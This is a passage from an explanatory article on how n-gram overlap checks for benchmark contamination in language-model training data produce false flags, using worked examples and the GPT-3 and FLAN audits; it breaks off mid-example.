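# False contamination flags on templated, formulaic and very short benchmark items

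## How an overlap check works and how it flags an item the model never saw

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers, which developers use to score and compare language models. An item is one question with its answer and any accompanying passage. Models learn from a training corpus, a very large body of text mostly from the web, where most benchmarks also appear. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-source models, items enter the corpus because web pages quote them, developers build synthetic training data from benchmark problems, and public datasets sometimes include the test portion. Contamination is the presence of a benchmark item, or enough of it to help, in a model's training data. A contaminated model may give the right answer from memory, in which case its score overstates its skill.

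Training corpora are too large for people to read in full, so developers use a program to check them for benchmark items. The Pile, a public collection of web text, books, code and email, contains 334 billion tokens, according to *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024). A token is the unit in which a model reads text, either a common word or a piece of a rarer one. An overlap check searches the training data for strings that also occur in a benchmark item. If it finds enough of them, it flags the item as contaminated. The flag rate is the share of the benchmark's items that are flagged.

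An overlap check compares only strings, so it can make two kinds of error. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) notes that a simple paraphrase of an item escapes the search and that texts with quite different meanings can share wording. The first problem produces a missed item, which is contaminated but not flagged. The second produces a false flag, where the check flags an item that was not in the training data.

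The strings are usually n-grams, runs of n consecutive words or tokens. A text of m tokens contains m − n + 1 of them. In a 20-token text, the first 8-gram covers tokens 1 to 8, the second covers tokens 2 to 9, and the thirteenth and last covers tokens 13 to 20. Some studies count words and others count tokens. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which presents a search engine for internet-sized corpora, instead cuts each item into 50-character strings, starting a new one at every word. Some checks also convert the text to lower case and strip the punctuation before searching. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites two early audits, one of GPT-3 and one of the web corpus C4, whose n-gram lengths and clean-up steps differ so much that their results are not directly comparable.

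Developers use flags in two ways. Before training, they can delete the documents that overlap with benchmark items. The *K2-Horizon* developers indexed all the 8-token n-grams in the benchmarks and removed every training document that contained a match. After training, developers can use the flags to estimate how much contamination has inflated a score. The direct method is to train the model twice, once with the items in the corpus and once without, as Jiang and colleagues did with small models of 124 million parameters. This is too expensive for a large model, so developers can instead set aside the flagged items and score the model again on the rest, called the clean subset. If the model does worse on the clean subset than on the whole benchmark, the flagged items may have given it an advantage.

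Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, call this difference the estimated performance gain, or EPG:

EPG = score on the whole benchmark − score on the clean subset

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 items correctly, and a check flags 200 of them. If the model got 160 of the flagged items right (80%) and 540 of the other 800 (67.5%), the EPG is 70 − 67.5 = 2.5 percentage points. This equals the flag rate times the accuracy gap between flagged and clean items, 0.2 × 12.5. Singh and colleagues stress that the estimate is only a correlation, because the flagged items may have been easier anyway. It also depends on the flags being right, since every false flag puts an uncontaminated item in the flagged group.

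### Three scoring rules on one word problem

Finding a match is only half of a check. The other half is a rule that turns matches into a verdict, and the rules in use can disagree sharply about the same evidence. Take an invented problem, and count each word or number as one token:

*At the end of the day the baker has 12 rolls left. How many did she sell out of 40?*

The problem has 20 tokens. Suppose it appears nowhere in the corpus, and the check looks for 8-grams and ignores punctuation. A novel about a village contains "at the end of the day the baker has", a match of nine tokens. A forum thread about raffle tickets contains "how many did she sell out of 40", a match of eight. Nothing else in the corpus matches.

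Under the simplest rule, any single match flags the item. This rule flags the baker problem, and a match with either the novel or the forum thread would have been enough. According to Singh and colleagues, OpenAI applied this rule to GPT-3 in 2020.

A second family of rules measures how much of the item the matches cover. The two matches cover 17 of the 20 tokens, which gives a contamination score of 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. The check flags any item that scores above a threshold the developer chooses. At a threshold of 0.8, it flags the baker problem as contaminated. A variant counts n-grams instead of tokens. The nine-token match contains two 8-grams and the eight-token match contains one, so 3 of the item's 13 n-grams match, which gives a much lower score of 0.23.

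The third rule counts only the longest single match, as a share of the item's length. For the baker problem that is 9 of 20 tokens, or 0.45, so the item passes at a threshold of 0.8. Singh and colleagues introduced this rule partly to handle cases like this, in which scraps from unrelated documents add up to a high score although no document contains much of the item. In the example, no document contains the words "12 rolls left", which are essential to the problem.

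The same search can therefore yield a flag or a score of 0.85, 0.23 or 0.45, depending on the rule. The threshold is another choice that the method doesn't determine. *Infini-gram mini* classifies an item as clean if less than 20% of its strings occur in the corpus, suspicious if at least 20% but less than 80% do, and dirty if 80% or more do. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on compact models for robots and other devices, uses a threshold of 0.8 on its own overlap score, with manual inspection of borderline cases. Even a perfect score under the second rule doesn't show that the model saw the item. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, point out that every n-gram of an unseen text can occur in the training data, each in a different document, though this becomes less likely as n grows.

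### Many windows

The baker problem's matches came from two accidents. A known-unseen control can show how often such accidents happen. This is text the model cannot have seen, usually because it was written after training, so any matches arise without a leak. Merrill and colleagues took 500 documents (Reddit posts and scientific papers) written after data collection for the Pile had ended, and checked the first 1,000 tokens of each against the Pile. They found 95% of the two-token runs there, but only about 2% of the ten-token runs.

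Two per cent looks safe, but the any-match rule gives every window in the item its own chance to go wrong. If each of k windows matches by chance with probability p, then none of them matches with probability (1 − p)^k, and the rule flags the item with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 0.02 and k = 50, the chance of a false flag is about 64%. A 59-token item, a short paragraph, contains 50 ten-token windows. A check that judges 98% of windows correctly would therefore flag nearly two thirds of unseen items of that length.

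The formula simplifies by treating the windows as independent. Neighbouring windows share all but one of their tokens, so chance matches tend to clump. If they always came in runs of five, the same 2% would mean an average of 0.2 runs per item, and the probability of a flag would fall to roughly 18%. The true figure for a given benchmark also depends on p, which rises with the size of the corpus and varies greatly with the kind of text.

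Duan and colleagues measured how much unseen text overlaps with training data. They took documents that the Pile's compilers had held out of the training portion, cut them to at most 200 words, and counted what share of their 7-word n-grams occurred in the training portion. The average was 32.5% for Wikipedia, 41.0% for biomedical papers, 62.3% for court opinions and 76.9% for computer code. DM Mathematics, a set of exercises that a program generates from fixed patterns, averaged 72.8%. Part of this overlap could reflect near-copies that survived the removal of duplicate documents. In a stricter test, Wikipedia articles created from August 2023 on, more than three years after the Pile's copy of Wikipedia, still shared 13.9% of their 7-word n-grams with the Pile. Duan and colleagues attribute such overlap to common phrasings, quotations and the conventions of each field. They regard it as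 a property of natural language that a cleaner split of the data would not remove.

Longer n-grams reduce the overlap but don't eliminate it. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) set out to assemble texts that the open model OLMo 2 had demonstrably not trained on. They discarded every candidate with 20% or more of its 13-token n-grams in the model's corpus. The remaining texts still shared an average of 5.31% of their n-grams with the corpus, and those from held-out problems in GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, shared 6.65%. For two sources, arXiv papers and a collection of mathematical proofs and code, no candidates passed the filter, so an overlap check with the same 20% threshold would have flagged them all.

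Chance explains short matches well, but it explains hardly any long ones. Merrill and colleagues calculated that, if most words in a text are hard to predict from what precedes them, almost all runs of 23 tokens or more should be new in text that has not leaked. Yet a quarter of the Pile's validation documents, which its compilers had set aside for testing, share a run of 50 tokens with the training portion. Chance cannot account for that, and Merrill and colleagues interpret it as real contamination. Some long matches, however, come from copying that has nothing to do with the benchmark.

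### Shared wording

People repeat set phrases word for word, at any length. In Merrill and colleagues' control documents, all written after the cutoff, the longest run that also occurred in the Pile was 66 tokens. One 64-token run from the opening of the Apache software licence occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile. Any one of those copies would be enough to flag a programming item that opens with the licence text, and raising n from 8 to 13 or even to 50 would not prevent it.

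Benchmarks also contain boilerplate. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) counted 6,519 occurrences of "Express your answer as a common fraction", a stock ending for mathematics problems, in the training corpus of OLMo 2. A check that flags an item when any run of seven words matches the corpus would flag every item with this ending, whatever the problem was about. Singh and colleagues give other examples, including "is to the left of the red ball", from a program-generated benchmark that tests spatial reasoning.

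The formula above treats items as independent, so it predicts chance matches scattered across the benchmark. When items share a sentence, one match to that sentence flags them all. If 600 of 1,000 items contain the same instruction and a single web page also contains it, the any-match rule flags at least 60% of the benchmark. Those 600 items might all have been clean before that page entered the corpus.

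A rule based on coverage avoids this problem as long as the shared sentence is a small part of the item. A nine-token instruction covers 20% of a 45-token problem, which is below most thresholds. The rule works less well for templated items, which are made by filling slots in fixed wording. For example, a 30-token template might have two one-token slots that divide the fixed text into stretches of 9, 9 and 10 tokens. If the corpus contains the same template with other fillings, 28 of the 30 tokens match and the coverage score is 0.93. The longest-match rule and the variant that counts n-grams give much lower scores because the slots break up the match. The longest single match is 10 tokens, a score of 0.33, and only 7 of the item's 23 8-grams lie wholly within the fixed text, a score of 0.30.

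Whether such an item deserves a flag is debatable. The item was not in the training data, so the flag is false by the definition above. But *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), a taxonomy of the ways test data can lose their value, treats heavy exposure to a pattern as a type of contamination in its own right, on the grounds that a model that has seen the pattern often enough can skip the reasoning the test was designed to elicit. Even so, an overlap check is a poor way to detect that problem, because a match on fixed wording does not show whether the corpus contains one copy of the template or a million.

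### Short items

A single 8-token match covers 80% of a 10-token item and 8% of a 100-token item. The evidence is the same in both cases, eight consecutive tokens somewhere in the corpus, but any coverage threshold between 8% and 80% flags only the short item. The longest-match rule doesn't prevent this, because when there is only one match, its length is the total coverage.

The any-match rule errs the other way, because a long item has more windows and so more chances of an accidental match. The following table shows both effects for 8-token n-grams, with p held at 0.02 for simplicity. The real rate for 8-token runs must be at least as high as for 10-token runs, because every matching 10-token run contains matching 8-token runs.

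| Item length (tokens) | Number of 8-grams | Chance of a flag under the any-match rule | Share of the item that one 8-token match covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | none | no 8-gram to match |
| 10 | 3 | 6% | 80% |
| 20 | 13 | 23% | 40% |
| 57 | 50 | 64% | 14% |
| 100 | 93 | 85% | 8% |

Switching from an any-match rule to a coverage rule to spare long items shifts the risk of false flags onto short ones. A benchmark of one-line questions can have a much lower flag rate than a benchmark of long passages under the any-match rule and a much higher one under the coverage rule, even if the corpus contained as much of one benchmark as of the other.

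Items shorter than n, in the first row of the table, are a separate difficulty because they contain no n-gram to look up. If the check passes them as clean, it will miss any that leaked. If it searches for the whole item as one string, a six-word question in ordinary English may turn up on pages that have nothing to do with the benchmark. Reducing n for the whole benchmark raises p sharply for every item, since 95% of two-token runs in new text are already in the Pile. *Infini-gram mini* avoids part of the problem by checking only the question, which is usually long enough to identify an item. It leaves out the answer, which may be a single number or the text of one multiple-choice option, so it doesn't show whether the answer leaked too.

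### Three meanings of "false positive"

*A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) found no agreed definition of contamination, so there is no agreed definition of a mistaken flag either. Writers use "false positive" for at least three different situations.

In the simplest case, the item shares nothing with the training data except words that any text might contain. The baker problem is an example, and so is an item that shares only its closing instruction. Everyone counts flags on such items as errors.

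In another case the corpus contains the passage on which an item rests, but not the question or the answer. This is common in reading comprehension, where benchmark makers often write questions about a paragraph from Wikipedia. The match is real and may be hundreds of tokens long. Whether it amounts to contamination depends on how much the passage helps the model, which Jiang and colleagues tested. They trained small GPT-2 models on three versions of a corpus: one without the test material, one with the input texts only, and one with texts, prompts and answers together. On SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia passages, the model scored 9.07 without the material, 9.78 with the texts and 11.45 with everything. (The scale runs to 100 and measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one.) The texts alone brought about three tenths of the full gain. On SST-2, which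 asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, the texts alone helped more than texts with answers. The models were weak, and close to guessing on SST-2, so the exact sizes of these effects mean little. But the experiment does count against the assumption that a passage without its questions is always harmless. *Benchmark Contamination* lists leaked source material as a type of contamination, so auditors may disagree about whether such a match is a false positive.

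In the remaining and most contentious case, the item was in the corpus, with both question and answer, but the model did no better for it. *Excess Separability* adopts an earlier distinction between memorisation, where the model has stored the item, and exploitation, where the stored item changes the answer. A model can memorise an item without exploiting it. Some of the work that Cheng and colleagues survey defines contamination to exclude overlap that brings no benefit. Singh and colleagues build their method on a similar premise, counting flags as false positives when the flagged items bring no measurable gain. That is reasonable for someone who only wants to know whether a score is inflated.

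Singh and colleagues' method counts a flag as false when the flagged items bring a model no significant gain. As they acknowledge, this means the same flag can be false for one model and true for a larger one trained on the same data. For the Pythia models, a series of fairly small open models, lenient settings flagged up to around 90% of some mathematics and programming benchmarks, with no significant gain. The method counts these flags as false, but the items may have been in the corpus all along, and the models may simply have been too weak to benefit from them. Singh and colleagues also found items that looked like false positives for smaller Llama models but helped larger ones trained on the same data.

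The ambiguity also affects how we interpret experiments. Jiang and colleagues deleted every document that n-gram rules marked as contaminated from their corpus, then retrained the model. In some runs this removed more than 30% of all tokens, but the model's scores stayed about the same. Jiang and colleagues took this as a sign that many of the deleted documents were not contaminated. They may well be right, since leaked benchmark items could not plausibly fill a third of a corpus. But we can't tell from this result alone whether the documents contained no benchmark material or contained some and the 124-million-parameter model learned nothing from it.

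Later disputes over high flag rates arise partly because writers mean different things by "false positive". Suppose a check flags 100 items. For 40 of them, the corpus contains only stock wording. For 35, it contains the source passage, but this did not help the model. For 15, it contains the whole item, but this did not help either. For the last 10, it contains the whole item and the model benefited. An auditor who counts only the first group as false positives will report 40, one who counts the first two groups will report 75, and one who counts the first three will report 90, all from the same search.

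## 2020: GPT-3 and the first catalogue of false flags

Nearly all of these cases turned up together when OpenAI audited GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced the model, which had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned mostly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. OpenAI tested it on dozens of benchmarks, many of which are also on the web. OpenAI had already checked its previous model, GPT-2, for overlap between training and test data. GPT-2 did moderately better on overlapping text, but too little text overlapped to change the results. GPT-3 and its training data were each about a hundred times larger.

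### A filter with a bug

GPT-3's developers originally planned to prevent contamination. Before training, they searched the corpus for any run of 13 words that also occurred in a benchmark. They cut out each match along with a 200-character window around it, then discarded any remaining piece shorter than 200 characters. If the cuts split a document into more than ten pieces, they deleted the whole document. An earlier version of the filter deleted any document with a single match, which removed long documents too readily. For example, it deleted a book if a benchmark used a Wikipedia article that quoted one line of the book.

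The filter also ignored any 13-gram that occurred in more than ten training documents. The developers inspected these and found that most contained common cultural phrases, legal boilerplate and similar text that they wanted the model to learn. The cut-off keeps the filter from flagging text such as a software licence that opens thousands of files. But if a dozen websites have copied a benchmark item, the filter ignores its 13-grams too, although a model is more likely to memorise an item that appears a dozen times in its training data than one that appears once.

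A bug then made the filter fail on long documents such as books. The developers discovered this only when they measured the overlap, and by then retraining GPT-3 would have cost too much. They had to use clean subsets to estimate how much the overlap had affected the scores.

### The rule

They wanted a clean subset they could trust, so they flagged anything that might conceivably be contaminated and expected some of the flags to be false. They set n separately for each benchmark. If L is the length in words that only 5% of the benchmark's items fall below, ignoring punctuation and capitals, then for ordinary benchmarks

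n = min(13, max(8, L))

Because n is based on the 5th percentile of item length, nearly every item is long enough to contain an n-gram, unless the floor of 8 raises n. Brown and colleagues added the floor because shorter runs produced too many accidental matches, but they exempted word puzzles built for the study. They set the ceiling of 13 to keep the computation manageable. TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, had an n of 10, and the reading-comprehension benchmarks had an n of 13. Brown and colleagues flagged an item as "dirty" if it had even one match with any training document.

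Brown and colleagues describe an exemption for common 13-grams in the filter but not in their definition of a dirty item, so boilerplate they had deliberately left in the corpus could still flag an item. The search also covered the whole corpus, although GPT-3 trained on only about 40% of the Common Crawl documents in it. If an item's only match was in Common Crawl, GPT-3 had probably not trained on that page. Wikipedia, by contrast, went through training more than three times.

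The paper treats items shorter than n in two different ways. In the main text, the check flags such an item if the whole item occurs in the corpus. In the appendix, Brown and colleagues write that items of fewer than eight words produce many false positives, and that they ignored these items except in the word puzzles.

The check flagged more than half the items in nine of the 42 sets of results. It flagged 1.5% of HellaSwag and none of the 1,267 pronoun puzzles in Winogrande. The table shows the most relevant results. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except that QuAC, SQuAD and DROP use F1, the word-overlap measure introduced earlier with SQuAD, and translation uses BLEU, which compares the model's wording with a human translation.

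| Benchmark | n (words) | Flag rate | Score on flagged items | Score on clean subset | EPG (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC | 13 | 99% | 44.3 | 54.1 | −9.8 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 13 | 94% | 69.9 | 68.4 | 1.4 |
| DROP | 13 | 93% | 37.0 | 29.5 | 7.0 |
| Symbol insertion | 7 | 86% | 66.8 | 67.1 | −0.2 |
| Winograd | 9 | 60% | 90.2 | 86.2 | 2.4 |
| LAMBADA | 13 | 43% | 86.9 | 86.0 | 0.4 |
| PIQA | 8 | 29% | 89.9 | 79.3 | 3.0 |
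| German to English | 12 | 25% | 47.4 | 40.8 | 2.2 |
| Anagrams 2 | 2 | 7% | 76.2 | 37.4 | 2.8 |
| Reversed words | 2 | 7% | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Brown and colleagues measured the relative change from the overall score to the clean score. They took a clean score more than 1% or 2% below the overall score as a hint that the model had overfitted to items it had seen. They write that a clean score well above the overall score may mean that the check had flagged the easier items, but the flagged items must be the harder ones, since removing them raised the score. Relative changes can mislead when scores are tiny. The reversed words task has the largest relative drop in their results, 26%, but its score only fell from 0.4% to 0.3%.

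### Passages without their questions

QuAC and DROP, like SQuAD, ask questions about a passage. The check flagged more than 90% of the items in each. Every match that Brown and colleagues inspected contained the passage but not the questions or answers, and for DROP they confirmed this for every matching training document. They concluded that the model had gained background information but couldn't have memorised the answer to a particular question. The test prompt also included the passage, so remembering it should have added little.

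That argument is convincing about direct copying of answers, but it doesn't show that the passages brought no benefit. Jiang and colleagues' small models gained a little from SQuAD texts alone. But GPT-3's results don't look like a consistent benefit from familiar passages. It scored much lower on flagged items than on clean ones in QuAC, slightly higher in SQuAD and much higher in DROP.

A better explanation is that the few items left in the clean subset were unusual. QuAC had only 38 clean items out of 7,353, too few to support any conclusion about the other 7,315. DROP had 638, but both benchmarks ask many questions about each passage, and one match in a passage flags them all, so the clean items come in batches from the few passages without a match. DROP's gap of 7.5 points is therefore weaker evidence than it would be with 638 independent items. Brown and colleagues likewise attributed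 the DROP result to a clean subset that differed slightly from the rest.

The check found similar matches in a German–English translation test set drawn from news, where it flagged a quarter of the items. Removing them lowered the score by one to two BLEU points. In the flagged items that Brown and colleagues inspected, the matches were in one language only, mostly snippets about news events. None of these items had a German sentence paired with its English translation in the corpus.

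Later evidence suggests that such matches are not quite harmless. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, deliberately contaminated translation models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Leaked pairs of source and translation inflated the larger model's scores by up to 30 BLEU points, while leaked text in only one of the languages generally had a smaller and less consistent effect. Chance differences in how hard the news snippets were to translate fit GPT-3's results better than memorization does. Memorized English sentences could explain why the German gap was wider for translation into English (6.6 points) than out of it (2.7), but the same pattern should then have appeared with French and Romanian, where the check flagged between 14% and 21% of the sentences. In those languages, the flagged sentences scored between 0.5 and 2 points lower than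 the clean ones in both directions.

### Puzzles a few letters long

For the word puzzles, Brown and colleagues took the 10,000 most common English words of 5 to 14 letters and scrambled each in several ways. Anagrams 2 keeps the first two and last two letters in place, so an item looks like "volwskagen = volkswagen". Because each item is only two words long apart from the instruction, an eight-word minimum would not work, and they used 2-grams instead.

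With punctuation ignored, a 2-gram here is the puzzle followed by its answer. "Volwskagen volkswagen" is unlikely to occur on a web page by accident. Most of the pairs that did occur were ones the scrambling had left unchanged, such as "kayak = kayak", which would match any page with the same word twice in a row. Anagrams 2 fixes the first two and last two letters, so a five-letter word always comes out unchanged. Anagrams 1 fixes only the first and last letters, so a five-letter word with three different letters in the middle stays the same about one time in six. The check flagged 705 items in Anagrams 2 and 327 in Anagrams 1.

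GPT-3 did well on puzzles that already displayed their solution, solving 76.2% of the flagged items in Anagrams 2 and 37.4% of the clean ones. Removing the flagged items lowered the overall score by 2.8 points, about the same as for PIQA, where the overlap was much more worrying. The Anagrams 2 score fell because the check had removed the easiest puzzles, though anyone who saw only the EPG would suspect that the model had memorised answers. Palindromes had the same effect on the reversed-words task, because reversing a palindrome leaves it unchanged.

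The check failed on symbol insertion for another reason. In this task, the model had to restore a word that had a random space or punctuation mark between each pair of letters, such as "r e!c.i p r o c.a/l". The check ignored punctuation and spacing, so it discarded the characters that made the item a puzzle. It flagged 8,565 of the 10,000 items. GPT-3's scores on flagged and clean items were within 0.3 points of each other, as one would expect if the flags were unrelated to what it had learned.

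For three-digit arithmetic, Brown and colleagues used a different search that suited short items better. They looked for each complete problem, written either with a plus or minus sign or with the operation spelled out, and found 17 of 2,000 additions and 2 of 2,000 subtractions. A sum is even shorter than most of the puzzles, but two particular three-digit numbers seldom appear on either side of a plus sign by chance, so the search was unlikely to produce many false flags. It would have missed sums set out in columns, but some of GPT-3's errors came from failing to carry a one, which suggests that it was calculating answers rather than recalling them.

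### PIQA and the smaller model

PIQA tests practical knowledge of everyday objects. Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2019) paid people to look at a page on instructables.com, a do-it-yourself site, and then write a goal, a way to achieve it and a similar "trick" solution that would fail. They asked the writers to take inspiration from the page rather than summarise it, but some evidently copied. GPT-3's corpus contained some of the pages, and the contamination check flagged 29% of the items. OpenAI had assembled the corpus before the benchmark appeared, so the model can't have seen the finished items.

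As with SQuAD, the source is in the corpus and the question is absent, but PIQA's source could give away the answer. GPT-3's multiple-choice tests used likelihood scoring, in which the model's choice is the answer text to which it assigns the highest probability. In roughly 60% of PIQA items, the two solutions differ by only one or two words. If a writer copied the correct solution from a web page and changed a word to make the incorrect one, a model that had memorized the page would assign the correct version a higher probability even without knowing anything about the objects involved.

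GPT-3's PIQA score fell from 82.3% to 79.3% on the clean subset. Brown and colleagues found a similar drop for a model 25 times smaller, which had much less capacity to memorise. If memorisation were responsible, the larger model should have lost more. They therefore suspected that the copied items were just easier, but they acknowledged that they couldn't prove it and marked the result with an asterisk.

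The comparison is a good way to test the two explanations because it requires no retraining, but it is weaker evidence if the smaller model also remembers test items. A model 25 times smaller than GPT-3 has about 7 billion parameters, close to the 8-billion-parameter model that gained up to 30 BLEU points in the experiments by Kocyigit and colleagues, so it can't be treated as a model without memory. Those experiments do support the reasoning behind the comparison, since the inflation was 2.5 times larger at 8 billion parameters than at 1 billion. Memory alone would therefore be unlikely to produce equal drops in two models that differ 25-fold in size. The evidence favours easier items as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out a modest contribution from remembered pages.

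Whether GPT-3 beat earlier models on the test depends on which explanation is right. RoBERTa, the best model that Bisk and colleagues tested, scored 79.2% on the same portion of the benchmark after training specifically for the task. GPT-3's lead of about three points disappears if its clean score is used instead of its overall score. But if the flagged items were easier, they were presumably easier for RoBERTa too, so it would be unfair to GPT-3 to compare its score on the harder items with RoBERTa's score on all of them.

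### Items that were in the corpus

Some of the overlap was real. The bug had left four Wikipedia-based language-modelling benchmarks and the Children's Book Test almost entirely in the training data. No usable clean subset remained, so Brown and colleagues dropped the results on all five from the paper.

They also found 132 Winograd schemas in the corpus. In a Winograd schema, the model has to work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, such as "he" in "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy". The paper's main text gives a flag rate of 45%, which would be 123 of the 273 items, fewer than the 132 found. Its detailed results list 164 flagged items, or 60%. GPT-3 scored 2.4 points lower on the clean subset than on the full set, and the paper marked this result with an asterisk too.

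A copied schema may be of little use to a model, however, because its pronoun is as ambiguous as the one in the test, unless the web page also prints the answer. Emami, Trischler and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks*, studied this with two other models, BERT and RoBERTa. They scored each item by how closely any training sentence resembled it, and found that the models were between 2 and 10 points more accurate on items with a similar sentence in the training data. On the original Winograd set, this advantage vanished for the closest matches, nearly all of which were exact copies. In a similar sentence such as "Tom could not lift Melissa because she was so heavy", the pronoun clearly refers to Melissa, so a model can learn something that a copy of the test sentence wouldn't teach it. An overlap check finds exact copies easily but is likely to miss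 sentences like this one. The result is only a correlation, since situations that people often write about may be easier to understand anyway, but it gives a reason why real contamination might leave a score unchanged.

The other notable case was LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage. Brown and colleagues judged that much of the overlap was genuine, but the clean subset scored within half a point of the whole. They had presented the passages with a blank to fill in, which prevents the model from simply continuing a memorised text, and they also ran the test without blanks. The gap between flagged and clean items was 0.9 points with blanks and 1.3 without. Memorisation would produce a larger gap without blanks, but the difference is very small compared with the 18 points by which GPT-3 had beaten the previous record.

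### Two explanations for the same numbers

Across most of the benchmarks, the flag rate had no visible relation to the change in score. Brown and colleagues concluded that either their method had substantially overestimated contamination or contamination had little effect on performance.

The clean-subset comparison can't show how many of the flagged items had leaked. If flagged and clean items were equally difficult, the 0.9-point gap on LAMBADA could mean that all 2,209 flagged items had leaked and each leak raised the model's chance of a correct answer by about 0.9 percentage points on average. It could also mean that only a tenth had leaked, the rest were false flags, and each leak raised that chance by about 9 points. If the flagged items were slightly harder than the others, the difference in difficulty would hide part of the effect of a leak, which could then be larger still.

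Brown and colleagues recognised this last possibility but thought it unlikely that memorisation and difficulty would cancel out so exactly on so many benchmarks. They also noted that smaller models showed much the same changes in score. Both points count against a large hidden effect across the benchmarks, but they do not help to separate false flags from harmless leaks, because either would produce changes near zero at every model size.

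Only reading the matches could tell the two explanations apart, and the developers inspected some of the heavily flagged benchmarks whose scores had barely moved. Except on LAMBADA, many of the flags were false or pointed to text that didn't give away the answer. Each explanation therefore seems to be true for different benchmarks, but the inspection didn't produce a count of how many flags fit each one. Singh and colleagues, among the later critics of GPT-3's large n, concluded in 2024 that contamination may matter much more than developers had been reporting.

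An experiment that controls what the model has seen would settle the matter more directly. *Hubble* (2025) trained models on corpora with inserted test items, including some from PIQA. It inserted Winogrande items as either fill-in-the-blank sentences or multiple-choice questions and tested the models in both formats. This is relevant to the Winograd schemas that appeared in one form in GPT-3's training data and in another in its test. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) instead removed every training document that shared a 13-word run with a benchmark and trained a model of 1.34 billion parameters from scratch. The advantage it had found for one way of selecting training data remained, so contamination could not explain it. OpenAI could not afford such a test on GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

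GPT-3's rule is still in use despite the doubts about its results. *Tmax* (2026), a report on training models to work at a computer's command line, cites it as a standard protocol but counts any shared run of 13 tokens as a match, whereas GPT-3's limit was 13 words. At about 0.7 words per token, the average Brown and colleagues give for ordinary text, 13 tokens are roughly nine words, so the newer check is considerably more prone to accidental matches, although it flagged almost nothing in this case. When *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* applied the 13-word rule, the same kind of false flags recurred. Three benchmarks had unusually high overlap, and the matches were again in passages, not answers. One was BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. In 2020 the check had flagged 60% of it, and GPT-3 had scored 75.8% on the flagged items and 76.3% on the clean ones.

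## 2021 to 2023: larger training sets and stricter matching rules

Within two years of GPT-3, developers were training models on several times as much text. A larger corpus may contain more real copies of benchmark items, but it also makes accidental matches with unseen items more likely. Suppose a particular run of words has a 0.2% chance of occurring somewhere in a corpus. In a corpus five times as large, the chance is almost 1%. For an item with 50 such runs, the probability that an any-match rule flags it rises from about 10% to 39%. The real increase is smaller, because new web text repeats a good deal of old web text.

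Developers could compensate for larger training sets by raising n. Jiang and colleagues searched a 3.3-billion-token sample of the Pile for n-grams from a benchmark of news articles. The share of training documents with a match fell by a factor of about 2.5 with each increase in n, from 3.48% at n = 9 to 1.32% at n = 10 and 0.54% at n = 11. At that rate, raising n by two words would offset a fivefold increase in text. But Singh and colleagues later found that an n above 8 misses contaminated items.

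### FLAN: GPT-3's rule on five times as much text

*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) introduced Google's FLAN, a model with 137 billion parameters that was trained further on tasks phrased as instructions. The paper repeated OpenAI's contamination check on 26 of the same benchmarks, with the same n-gram length in words for each and the same any-match rule. This came close to a natural experiment on corpus size, since FLAN's corpus had about 2.5 trillion tokens, against 500 billion for GPT-3.

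| Benchmark | n (words) | Flag rate for GPT-3 | Flag rate for FLAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 1 | 13 | 20% | 99% |
| ANLI, round 3 | 13 | 16% | 40% |
| ReCoRD | 13 | 61% | 68% |
| PIQA | 8 | 29% | 51% |
| RTE | 13 | 8% | 34% |
| ARC (Easy) | 11 | 4% | 20% |
| German to English | 12 | 25% | 14% |
| BoolQ | 13 | 60% | 23% |

The flag rate rose on 20 of the 26 benchmarks. Wei and colleagues warned that a corpus almost five times the size of GPT-3's might produce more false positives. The table is consistent with that but can't prove it, because the two corpora also differed in content. The rate for BoolQ fell by more than half, which adding text alone could not have caused.

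The largest increase probably had little to do with chance. ANLI gives the model a short passage and asks whether a statement follows from it. Its first two rounds use Wikipedia passages collected in 2019, and Wei and colleagues suggest that their newer copy of Wikipedia contained these passages. In about 97% of the first-round overlaps, the passage matched but the statement did not. Wei and colleagues think this is unlikely to have helped the model, since the statement was still new.

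Wei and colleagues were more concerned about ReCoRD and PIQA, and marked both results with an asterisk. In ReCoRD, the model fills a gap in a sentence about a news story, so having seen the complete sentence may help, as with PIQA. Apart from benchmarks where nearly every item was flagged, these were the only two on which the clean score was more than 1% below the overall score.

The drops are weak evidence. ReCoRD fell from 4.6 to 4.5 and PIQA from 23.7 to 23.3, but removing the same number of items at random would typically move these scores by about 0.3 points and one point. The scores are also oddly low. PIQA offers two choices, so guessing would give 50%, and its score in FLAN's main results is about 81%. This may be because Wei and colleagues used a single prompt wording for the contamination analysis. The location of the matches is more informative. The check flagged 942 PIQA items,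 but both the goal and the solution overlapped with the corpus in only 93 of them. In ReCoRD, the sentence with the gap overlapped in 2,320 of 10,000 items. These items are much better candidates for real exposure than the other flagged items.

### Two items for comparing the rules

Developers of later models changed the rule, and each change removed some false flags but introduced others or missed contaminated items. Two invented items illustrate these trade-offs. Each word counts as one token here, so rules stated in words and in tokens can be compared.

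The short item has 12 tokens: *What is the name of the river that flows through New Orleans?* It is not in the corpus, but a travel page in the corpus contains the same question about New York, which matches the first 11 tokens.

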